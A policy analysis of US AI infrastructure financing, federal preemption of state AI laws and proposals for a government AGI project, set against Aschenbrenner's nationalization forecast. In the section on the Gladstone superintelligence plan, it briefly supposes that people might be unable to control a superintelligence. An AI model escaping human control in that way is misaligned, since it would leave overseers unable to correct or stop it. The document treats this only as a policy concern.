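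By August 2026, OpenAI had agreed to lease about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity for 20 years on a campus in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, will build, own and operate the campus, and OpenAI will start paying for each part only when it is ready (OpenAI, 2026). Nvidia, the site's only chip supplier, agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of the lease and power payments, according to *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (Axios, 2026). Nvidia would cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI gave up the lease and no other tenant was found, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026).

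Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejected the charge of circular financing, arguing that OpenAI will pay the rent. His argument holds as long as OpenAI's customers keep paying. If they stop, Nvidia would lose OpenAI as a customer and have to pay on its guarantee at the same time.

### Announced and operating capacity

Stargate's published totals mostly count contracts. In September 2025 the partners announced five more sites, chosen from over 300 proposals in more than 30 states. According to SoftBank (2025), these sites brought the plan to nearly 7 GW and over $400 billion within three years, including an agreement between OpenAI and Oracle worth more than $300 billion. In April 2026 OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced that the company had already passed its goal of securing 10 GW in the United States by 2029. Bloomberg's *OpenAI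 Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) explained that OpenAI counted capacity as secured once it had signed contracts for it.

The research group Epoch AI uses satellite images, regulatory filings and company statements to estimate what is actually running. In April 2026, its *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found construction activity at seven American sites, with over 9 GW planned by 2029, comparable to New York City's peak electricity demand.

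| Site | Planned power, whole site | Owner of the chips | Electricity | Projected completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Oracle | On-site gas and grid | 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Oracle | On-site gas | Late 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Oracle | On-site gas | Late 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | SoftBank | On-site, type unknown | Late 2028 |
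| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Oracle | Grid | Late 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Oracle | Grid | Late 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | SoftBank | Grid | Unknown |

Only Abilene was running at the time. Epoch AI first put the site's capacity at 0.6 GW, then halved the estimate to 0.3 GW a week later in an updated version of *OpenAI Stargate*. Oracle told investors on 10 September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts (MW). Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two opened by 1 November, which would bring the site to 824 MW. Those figures cover only the computers. With cooling and everything else, a finished Abilene uses about 1.2 GW.

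Elsewhere, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* recorded no working computers in July, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* listed that site as under construction in September. If the Abilene estimate is right, about an eighth of the capacity planned at the seven sites was running in late 2026. Abilene cost an estimated $31 billion, or 6% of the $500 billion target. Neither share counts money already spent on unfinished buildings or computing power that OpenAI rents from Microsoft and others.

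A large gap is normal two years into a plan that runs to 2029, so it does not show that Stargate has failed. Some of the plans have shrunk or moved, though. OpenAI dropped its plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW, and Microsoft took the 900 MW site next door, so the government did not need to step in.

### The rest of the private bill

Stargate is only part of the spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on buildings, equipment and other long-lived assets in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. For 2026, Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). These plans total up to $740 billion, 80% more than in 2025. Alphabet and Meta, though very profitable, are now spending more cash than their businesses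 bring in.

The federal budget has no single total for AI, so a ratio of private to federal spending depends on assumptions. Here are some that favour the government:

- Only half of the four companies' $740 billion goes to AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses, for example.
- The federal side gets credit for the whole of the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that provided $39 billion for chip factories and $11 billion for research. The figures come from *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, an essay that checks his predictions against events up to May 2026.
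- Agencies spend all $50 billion of that on AI in a single year.

That gives $370 billion of private money against $50 billion of federal money, or about seven to one. The calculation leaves out tax relief and military spending on AI, and adding another $50 billion for those would cut the ratio to just under four to one. It also leaves out Oracle, SoftBank, CoreWeave and every other private builder, so the true ratio is probably well above seven to one.

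Investors have also funded developers directly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 19 November 2026. The sale raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That was more than the CHIPS Act provided for the whole American chip industry. The shares rose 17% on the first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion.

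Aschenbrenner expected both private and public investment, with companies building enormous data centres before the government stepped in. The private investment boom is therefore consistent with his forecast, but it weakens one practical reason for a national project, that only a state could afford the machines.

### Land, permits, power and tax

The government's most tangible contribution is land. Biden's order of 14 January 2025 told the Pentagon and the Energy Department each to find at least three federal sites for frontier data centres. Companies would lease the land and pay for everything they built on it. Trump's Energy Department then listed 16 possible sites and in July 2025 chose four to start with. That month Trump replaced Biden's order with his own order on data-centre permits. It kept the offer of federal land and told the Commerce Department to arrange financial support for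 large projects, which could include loans, loan guarantees, grants and tax incentives.

The Pike County campus is the clearest example of such a deal. Part of it is on a former uranium enrichment site that was on the list of 16, according to CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*. A Department of Energy fact sheet (2026) lists the terms. The department leases the land to an SB Energy affiliate. SB Energy pays for $4.2 billion of new transmission equipment and for faster cleanup of the old plant, and it must give spare generating capacity to the public grid. The campus must also cut its electricity use or supply backup power in emergencies.

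Japan is to provide $33.3 billion for the gas plants, which total 9.2 GW, under the trade and investment agreement it reached with Trump in 2025. The agreement lets the president choose which American projects receive Japanese funds, so Washington is directing a large sum without owning it or asking Congress for it. However, the money pays for power stations and does not affect what OpenAI trains with the electricity.

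Tax relief reaches many more companies. A law that Trump signed on 4 July 2025 lets businesses deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they start using it, instead of spreading the deduction over several years. At the 21% corporate tax rate, a profitable company that buys $10 billion of servers cuts its tax by $2.1 billion that year. It would otherwise have got most of that over the next few years, so the benefit resembles an interest-free loan. Across hundreds of billions of dollars of servers, this is probably worth more to the industry than any federal grant. OpenAI gains little from it directly, because it loses money and rents most of its machines, but the companies it rents from can pass on some of the saving.

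These arrangements give the government no role in AI research or model releases. The published conditions of the Ohio deal cover electricity bills, the grid, cleanup and local jobs, and are similar to what a landlord or utility regulator might ask of any large factory.

### The argument over a federal backstop

On 5 November 2025 OpenAI came close to asking for a federal loan guarantee. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company wanted banks, private investors and perhaps the government to help finance its chips, and she used the word "backstop" for the guarantee. Under such a guarantee, taxpayers would repay the lenders if the borrower could not, so lenders would accept lower interest and finance more of each purchase.

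Friar withdrew the remark within hours, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had muddied her point. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, replied on X the next day that there would be "no federal bailout for AI." He said the country had at least five major frontier developers, so if one failed, others would take its place. He added that the administration did want to make permits and power generation easier. Altman then wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, though it had discussed guarantees for chip factories. OpenAI had nevertheless written to the White House science office in late October, asking it to widen a tax credit to cover AI data centres and servers as well as chip factories.

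Sacks's answer counts against Aschenbrenner's forecast of nationalization. Sacks treats frontier developers as ordinary businesses that can fail one at a time without serious harm to the country, and a government with that view has little reason to merge them into a national project. His answer is less convincing as a promise about what the government would do in a crisis. Oracle, SoftBank, CoreWeave, Nvidia and a number of banks all depend on OpenAI's payments, so its failure might damage several of the firms that were supposed to take its place. Trump's July order had already listed loan guarantees among the forms of support for data centres.

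Governments have broken similar resolutions before. In September 2008 American officials let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail, but a day later the Federal Reserve rescued the insurer AIG with an emergency loan, and the government took a stake of nearly 80%. A rescue of AI companies could also lead to public ownership, and the administration has already accepted shares in return for support, from the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. Nationalization would then result from a financial panic, whereas Aschenbrenner expects it to result from alarm about AI's power. A government that acquired a developer because of the company's debts might not want to direct its research.

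### Chips for the Gulf

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner asked whether anyone would "do the Manhattan Project in the UAE". He expected not, because an autocratic government hosting the machines could steal the models or seize the hardware. In May 2025 OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank, Cisco and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, announced Stargate UAE. That November the Trump administration authorised the sale of 70,000 advanced Nvidia GB300 chips to G42 and to HUMAIN, a Saudi company, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*.

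OpenAI's part of the planned campus in Abu Dhabi is to be 1 GW. The essay gives Stargate UAE's eventual size as 5 GW, which is the figure for the whole campus. The first stage, planned for the third quarter of 2026, was 200 MW, about a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for Abilene. Most of the compute OpenAI has announced is in the United States.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* is right to count the approval of large clusters in the Gulf against Aschenbrenner's forecast. He expected officials to come to see AI as something like a nuclear weapon, and officials who saw it that way would be unlikely to approve such clusters. Other export decisions also count against the forecast. In May 2025 the administration scrapped Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip sales country by country. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a less advanced chip, to China if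 the US government received 25% of the revenue.

There are two reasons not to overstate this. A cluster in Abu Dhabi can serve finished models to customers without ever training the most capable ones, and Aschenbrenner's worst fears are about that training. The sales also needed US government approval. G42 and HUMAIN need another licence for the next shipment of chips, so the government has let the business go ahead but can still stop it later.

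### The price of a takeover, and who holds the leverage

Private finance has made outright nationalization extremely expensive. At Anthropic's first-day price, half of the company would cost about $875 billion, and the Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. Buying shares on the market would not give the government control. According to Fortune, a single share held through a company of Anthropic's seven founders carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and a separate trust elects a majority of the board. A government that bought OpenAI would take on over a trillion dollars of bills, while Oracle, SoftBank and others would still own the machines.

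The price is much less of an obstacle to a project run through contracts, the kind Aschenbrenner describes. But the companies would have to agree, or the government would have to compel them, and a developer with a large commercial income can afford to turn a contract down. The frontier developers have millions of other customers, whereas Boeing's defence business depends on the Pentagon as its main buyer.

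Private finance protects the developers from government control best while the boom continues, but their high valuations may not last. If investors lost confidence, the companies' value would fall just when they needed help, and the government could gain a great deal of control for much less money.

In the meantime the companies depend on permits and power, which gives governments leverage over them, though much of it belongs to states and towns. In November 2026 Texas approved a gas plant of almost 2.6 GW for the Stargate campus in Shackelford County, Thomas (2026) reported in the Cleanview newsletter. The earlier permit had covered less than half of what the campus needed. The state's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had campaigned on pausing all data-centre permits until new safeguards were in place. Lordstown has banned future data centres. Two days after the November elections, OpenAI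 was promising to listen to local communities (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI promises to listen to communities on data centres after election result*).

The federal government has more influence in Pike County, where it owns part of the land. OpenAI intends to use that campus for frontier training, among other things, and expects the first 800 MW in 2028, the last year of Aschenbrenner's forecast window. A president who wanted influence over OpenAI's research could threaten to delay the environmental reviews or the remaining permits. The threat would be strongest before the buildings opened, but OpenAI could respond by moving its work to Texas or New Mexico, where it would need the governor's goodwill instead of the president's.

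## The campaign to override state AI laws

States control the land and power that AI companies need, and several have also passed laws on the models themselves. Since May 2025, Trump and his allies in Congress have tried repeatedly to override those laws, which is legally called *preemption*. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar the states from legislating on a whole subject. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no such bar for AI, and the main state laws on frontier models still stood.

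### What the states require

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as Biden's reporting requirement. Large developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and every frontier developer must publish a report with each new model. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of model weights, to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in danger.

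New York and Illinois followed California's design, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but both shortened the reporting deadline to 72 hours and raised the maximum fine for repeat violations from $1 million to $3 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois bill, SB 315, also requires independent audits. It was awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026, and lawyers were soon listing it as enacted, though its requirements had not yet taken effect.

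These laws leave the companies in control on all four questions. No state owns a developer, pays for its research or directs it, and none of the three laws requires a state's permission for a release. California came closer to controlling releases in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The disclosure duties are also light. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, points out that Elon Musk's company xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a cursory document, and that California has no realistic way to demand a better one.

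Repealing the laws would therefore give developers little control they don't already have. Preemption matters more for the stronger laws that states might pass in the next few years.

### Two defeats in Congress

House Republicans made the first attempt in May 2025, when they added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to the budget bill that Trump called the One Big Beautiful Bill. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, but it exempted laws that made AI easier to use. The bill included no federal safety rules in their place.

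The Senate could pass the budget bill with a simple majority, but only if each provision affected federal spending or revenue. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on broadband money. He then agreed to shorten it to five years to win over Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians. Blackburn abandoned the deal and moved to strike the ban. On 1 July 2025 the Senate struck it 99 to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

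That vote exaggerates the opposition. Once the ban was certain to fail, its supporters had little reason to vote to keep it. Cruz himself voted to remove it, then continued working for preemption.

Three weeks later, the administration returned to the idea of using money to influence state AI laws. Its AI Action Plan recommended steering federal AI funds away from states with "burdensome" AI rules. In the Plan, the administration promised not to interfere with "prudent" state laws but did not explain how officials would tell the two apart.

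In November 2025 Trump asked Congress to add a preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill. Members often attach unrelated provisions to that bill because Congress passes it every year. Republican leaders dropped the idea in early December. The news story *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* quotes John Thune, the Senate majority leader, calling the measure "controversial" and saying both sides were "kind of dug in". The story also describes a $150 million lobbying fight. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was one of the main groups defending state laws. It gets funding from donors concerned about AI safety and expects states to act faster than Congress.

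### Executive Order 14365, step by step

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It called for one "minimally burdensome" national standard in place of "50 discordant State ones". Until Congress passed one, agencies were to act against the state laws that Trump considered most excessive.

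The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. Its lawyers may argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful.

The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a review listing "onerous" state laws and those it was referring to the task force. At a minimum, it had to list laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are mainly disclosure laws, so the second category could cover them.

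States on the Commerce Department's list would lose access only to "non-deployment" funds from BEAD, a $42 billion federal programme to extend fast internet service. These funds are the money left after a state has paid to build its networks. Other agencies were to consider adding similar conditions to their own discretionary grants. A state that already had an offending law could still receive a grant if it signed a binding agreement not to enforce the law while the grant lasted.

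**Federal standards.** The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a national disclosure rule for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to truthful outputs. The theory is that a company deceives its customers if it makes a model's answers less accurate to comply with a state law.

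Two White House advisers were to draft a bill for Congress. They could not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on data centres and computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on a state's own purchases and use of AI. These exemptions limit only the proposed bill, so the task force can still sue over a child safety law, and the Commerce Department can still put one on its list.

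An executive order cannot cancel a state law. The Supremacy Clause gives priority to the Constitution, treaties and federal laws, and an executive order is none of these. Each step in such an order therefore depends on some other legal authority.

The lawsuits' interstate commerce argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, though nearly all of the affected farms were in other states. The argument is weaker still when a law covers companies with headquarters in California, as SB 53 mostly does. The FCC can preempt state laws by regulation, but only on subjects that Congress has assigned to it, and it is doubtful that its power over communications networks extends to AI models. A Federal Trade Commission policy statement only gives the agency's interpretation of the law it enforces, and a court can reject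 that interpretation.

A president can attach a condition to a grant only if Congress allows it. Trump's order applies the broadband condition only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". A state that lost funds would probably sue, arguing that Congress created the programme to extend internet service, not to influence AI policy.

### What the order produced

The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026. The Commerce Department's review and the Federal Trade Commission's statement were due by 11 March, but later that month the National Law Review still described both as due. The FCC's 90-day period would start only when the Commerce Department published its list. It is unclear whether the federal government has withheld broadband money or any other grant from a state because of an AI law.

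The clearest legal action concerns a Minnesota law unrelated to frontier safety. The law bans "nudify" tools, which turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes, and xAI sued to block it. The Justice Department took the company's side in August 2026, before a federal judge had decided whether to suspend the law (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The department filed a Statement of Interest (Raw Story, 2026, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*), a fairly mild form of intervention that gives the court the government's view without making the government a party to the case.

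In the order, Trump criticized only one state law by name, Colorado's law against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning AI decisions that disfavour protected groups. In July 2026 his administration issued a proposal against state AI laws it considered ideological, and again singled out Colorado's. The state had already repealed that law, as Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. The replacement, SB 189, is less strict for businesses.

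States kept adding to their powers. If Trump's order was meant to deter them from regulating AI, it had little effect on the largest ones. Hochul signed the RAISE Act in the same month as the order, and Illinois legislators passed their bill the following spring. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They alleged that the company had marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. The suits rely on general laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices, which every major preemption proposal would leave in place. In November New York's attorney general, Letitia James, created a unit to enforce the state's AI laws and investigate harm from AI, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

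### The 2026 recommendations

On 20 March 2026, the White House published the proposal for Congress that Trump had ordered, a four-page list of recommendations titled *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It asks Congress to preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens" and says that states should not regulate AI development, unduly burden the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it, or penalize developers when someone else uses a model to break the law.

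States would keep general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child protection. They would also keep control over where data centres go and how their own agencies use AI. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, presents the document as a follow-up to the December order and to at least two failed attempts at a moratorium.

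The White House also advised Congress not to create a new federal body to write rules for AI. Existing agencies would oversee AI in their own fields, such as medicine or finance, and industry would set many of the standards. National security agencies would learn what frontier models can do and plan for the dangers, partly by consulting developers. Under this plan, states could not regulate the training of a frontier model, and no federal agency would have the specific job of doing so. The White House also asked for a law to stop federal officials from coercing AI companies into changing content for partisan reasons.

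Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026) predicted that it would be "incredibly hard" for Congress to pass anything like this because the disagreements do not follow party lines. Two days earlier, Blackburn had released her own draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. It shares most of the White House's priorities but differs on copyright and developers' liability, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The Senate did pass a narrower bill in January 2026 that would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue, according to a bill tracker by the law firm Steptoe (2026).

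### The case for and against

Supporters of preemption argue that companies cannot build one product for 50 sets of rules. *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*, from the free-market R Street Institute, calls state AI laws "confusing, contradictory, and costly" and warns that they endanger American leadership. Trump argued in his order that the burden falls hardest on start-ups and that some states in effect regulate businesses outside their borders.

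The argument about cost is reasonable for companies that sell chatbots or hiring software, which face many different state laws, but weak for frontier developers. The California, New York and Illinois laws have nearly identical transparency rules, and their heaviest duties fall on companies with large revenues, so start-ups avoid most of the burden. A developer that meets New York's 72-hour deadline will easily meet California's usual 15 days.

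Many Democrats see preemption as a gift to the industry. Representative Yvette Clarke of New York called the March framework "Written by Big Tech, for Big Tech", Common Dreams reported. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI accepts that some state laws will be misguided but says most do not threaten national security or innovation, according to AlterNet's *Trump targets 'wrong villain'*. Republican opponents put more weight on states' rights. Governors Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and Ron DeSantis of Florida objected to a federal ban, and Blackburn did not want to give up Tennessee's protection for musicians before Congress had replaced it.

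Whether opponents in both parties accept preemption depends heavily on what would replace the state laws. The 2025 moratorium included no replacement, and 99 senators voted to remove it. By mid-2026, several Democrats were willing to accept preemption in return for federal safety rules. That trade brought more members of Congress into the talks, but it also meant that preemption would add federal regulation of AI as well as block state laws.

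### Bills that would let Washington stop a model

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Trahan had decided to support the bill because of the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model Anthropic had announced in April.

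The draft would bring most of the state rules into federal law and give CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, $100 million a year and regulatory powers. Large developers would have to hire a government-licensed private auditor within a year and repeat the audit every six months, but their models would not need licences. Fines could reach $1 million a day. Bullock notes that a company that hired an auditor and opened its records might not have to act on the auditor's findings.

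In exchange, states would lose the power for three years to enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Bullock, a lawyer at the same institute as Arnold, expects courts to read that phrase broadly, because judges have usually looked at what a state law does in practice rather than what it claims to regulate. For example, when a federal law barred states from regulating slaughterhouses, the Supreme Court did not let California get around it by banning the sale of the meat. Bullock applies the same reasoning to Idaho's child safety law for chatbots. The law regulates the companies that operate chatbots, but if those companies can comply only by retraining the model, a court might treat it as a law on development and strike it down.

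Bullock thinks the draft contains the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but that it would do more harm than good as written because it would block stronger state laws through 2029. He also thinks members of both parties would probably oppose it.

On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with three sponsors from each party. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said it concerned only the handful of companies building the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would preempt new state requirements for risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, but states would keep their powers to protect consumers and minors.

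The FRONTIER Act would also give the commerce secretary a power that the June draft lacked. According to the legislative tracker BillTrack50, the secretary could issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the development or deployment of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could therefore stop a training run as well as a release. The bill defines catastrophic risk as harm that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, according to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no action on the bill after House leaders sent it to two committees on the day it was introduced.

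Senate negotiators were discussing a similar power in September. Stan (2026), relaying a Reuters report in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, wrote that Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were working on a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not decided how much power the government would get or who would test the models, and they had not published any text.

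| Proposal | State laws it would override | Could an agency stop a model? | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, May 2025 | Most AI-specific laws, for ten years (later five) | No | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| White House recommendations, March 2026 | Laws on AI development and other "undue burdens" | No, and no new regulator | Congress had not enacted them |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating model development, for three years | No, though the government would license auditors | Remained a discussion draft; parts went into the FRONTIER Act |
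| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Yes, in an emergency | In House committees |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks, September 2026 | State AI laws, exact scope unsettled | Yes, subject to court review | No published text |

An earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, goes further than any of these. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would bar developers from releasing an advanced model unless they took part in an Energy Department testing programme. The department would also have to give Congress options for dealing with superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". The bill has not become law and would not itself nationalize anything, but it shows that nationalization had entered formal debate in Congress by 2025.

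### Where the power would go

The simplest reading of the campaign is that Trump wants to protect private companies from regulation, which would count against the forecast of a government AGI project. The 2025 moratorium and the March 2026 recommendations fit that reading, since neither would have created a federal regulator to replace the states. A government that planned to take charge of AI development soon would have had little reason to advise Congress against creating a body to oversee it.

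The later bills are harder to interpret because they would both move authority to Washington and expand it. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a training run, which California cannot do. Even the White House's argument against state regulation could justify federal control. Its recommendations describe AI development as "an inherently interstate phenomenon with key foreign policy and national security implications". Aschenbrenner starts from much the same premise and concludes that the national government must run the project.

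Bullock argues openly for building up federal power, though not for nationalization. He thinks AI might have extremely serious effects on national security within ten years, possibly within two. Serious regulation might then be necessary, and he argues that only the federal government would have the staff, expertise and constitutional authority for it. He wants Congress to start building that expertise now because an agency cannot acquire it in a few months. Like Biden's reporting duty, a well-funded CAISI would be as useful for ordinary safety regulation as for a government takeover.

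The federal government could also take over AI companies without preempting state laws. SB 53 does not stop the Pentagon from hiring a developer to train a model to federal specifications, or Congress from buying a company. If a state law obstructed a national project, Congress could override it in the same law that created the project. So the failure to preempt state laws so far does little to protect the companies from a takeover.

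Federal preemption can remove state rules with or without replacing them. In 1998 Congress barred states from taxing internet access and imposed no federal tax instead, much as the 2025 moratorium would have removed state AI rules without replacing them. The 2026 bills are closer to the law on nuclear power, under which a federal agency licenses every commercial reactor and states may not set their own radiation safety standards for them. Private companies have still owned most American reactors for decades, which shows that federal control over safety, even with licensing, can coexist with private ownership.

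The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act is narrower than reactor licensing, because a developer could train and release models without permission unless the commerce secretary intervened. It would let him halt research and give him partial control over releases, but it would not let him start a training run, choose its purpose or acquire the finished model. The power therefore falls well short of a government AGI project.

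Without such a law, officials have to improvise in a crisis. In June 2026 the administration used export controls to force a model off the market, and Bullock warns that the executive branch will keep acting in a "haphazard, legally suspect, case-by-case" manner until Congress gives it clear powers. A law that defined when officials could act and included a right to challenge them in court would give them a milder tool, but it could also make them used to stopping models and give them the staff to do it. The effect would depend heavily on how often the commerce secretary used the power and how readily judges overruled him.

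Federal enforcement is growing even without a new law. In November 2026 the Justice Department created a second AI task force, separate from the one that challenges state laws, to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI. The new task force is also the department's main link to a White House group called the Super Intelligence Force, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

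The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless both chambers pass it first. If it lapses, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control, and New York's RAISE Act is due to be in force by then.

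## Federal AI programmes and the calls for a Manhattan Project

By late 2026 the federal government was running a large AI-for-science programme and adapting commercial models for military use, but no known federal programme was building AGI. Building it would take researchers, chips, electricity and a great deal of money, whereas a law like the FRONTIER Act would let officials stop a company's model without having to build one.

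### The recommendation of November 2024

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) makes 32 recommendations, the first of which is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. The commission is a 12-member panel that advises Congress on the security effects of trade with China. It defined AGI as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Most definitions are less demanding, and many people would call such a system superintelligence.

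As first steps, the commission suggested that Congress give the executive branch money and authority to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Congress would also tell the defence secretary to give AI-related goods a "DX rating", the highest priority for government orders under the Defense Production Act.

Despite its name, the recommended "Manhattan Project" looks more like defence procurement than the wartime programme, in which the Army owned the factories and hired firms to run them. It would be a government AGI project only if officials directed the training, and the recommendation leaves open whether they would do that or just pay for the training and take the result.

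Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, argued that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* reports that he pointed to China's fast progress, and that the commission gave no specific funding plan. The commission's public case for an AGI race was thin. The introduction to its report mentions AI once, at the end of a list of industries that China subsidizes. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the commission's judgement that the United States and China are "neck and neck", but that judgement is about emerging technologies in general.

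All 12 members voted for the report as a whole, so the vote does not show how strongly each of them wanted an AGI programme. Congress had no duty to respond, and by December 2026 it had neither created nor funded such a programme. Biden left office two months after the report, and Trump's officials then wrote an AI Action Plan that relied on private developers.

### Plans for a superintelligence project

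The most detailed attempt to work out what a national project would involve was *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a consultancy on AI and national security. It drew on a year of work and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, laboratory researchers and constitutional lawyers. The Harrises blacked out some passages before publication.

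Their main concern is security. They believe that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier developer, and that Chinese-made parts in data centres could contain hidden means of spying or sabotage. A project that took over the companies' buildings would inherit both problems, so they want a new data centre designed for security from the start. They argue that construction of a gigawatt-scale site might have to begin within months if the most optimistic people in the industry are right about AGI. Readers cannot check much of the evidence on espionage because it comes from anonymous interviews.

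Harris and Harris leave open whether the government should nationalize the developers or hire them. They accept that people might be unable to control a superintelligence at all, and they want something like the nuclear chain of command to stop any one person or group from using it unchecked. Like Aschenbrenner, they expect officials to recognize the need for a project suddenly, which is why they plan it early.

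Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, had earlier suggested a US-led public-private partnership that would include allies. The partnership would start with a pilot project, grow if the pilot went well, and eventually absorb the remaining private efforts. Belfield thinks other countries would find this more legitimate and less threatening than a purely American project, but he warns that the institutions he describes could take decades to build.

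Critics doubted that the government could run such a project, or that China would allow it. The economist Sebastien Laye pointed out in the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025) that the leading researchers work for a handful of companies, and that nearly all the top teams trace back to Google DeepMind or OpenAI. He proposed that the government set goals, coordinate computing power and help with security, much as it had sped up Covid vaccines by working with drug companies. Laye also claimed that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's forecasting workshop had "confirmed" that a new Manhattan Project was not feasible. That overstates the result, since participants gave a government-led project a 34% chance.

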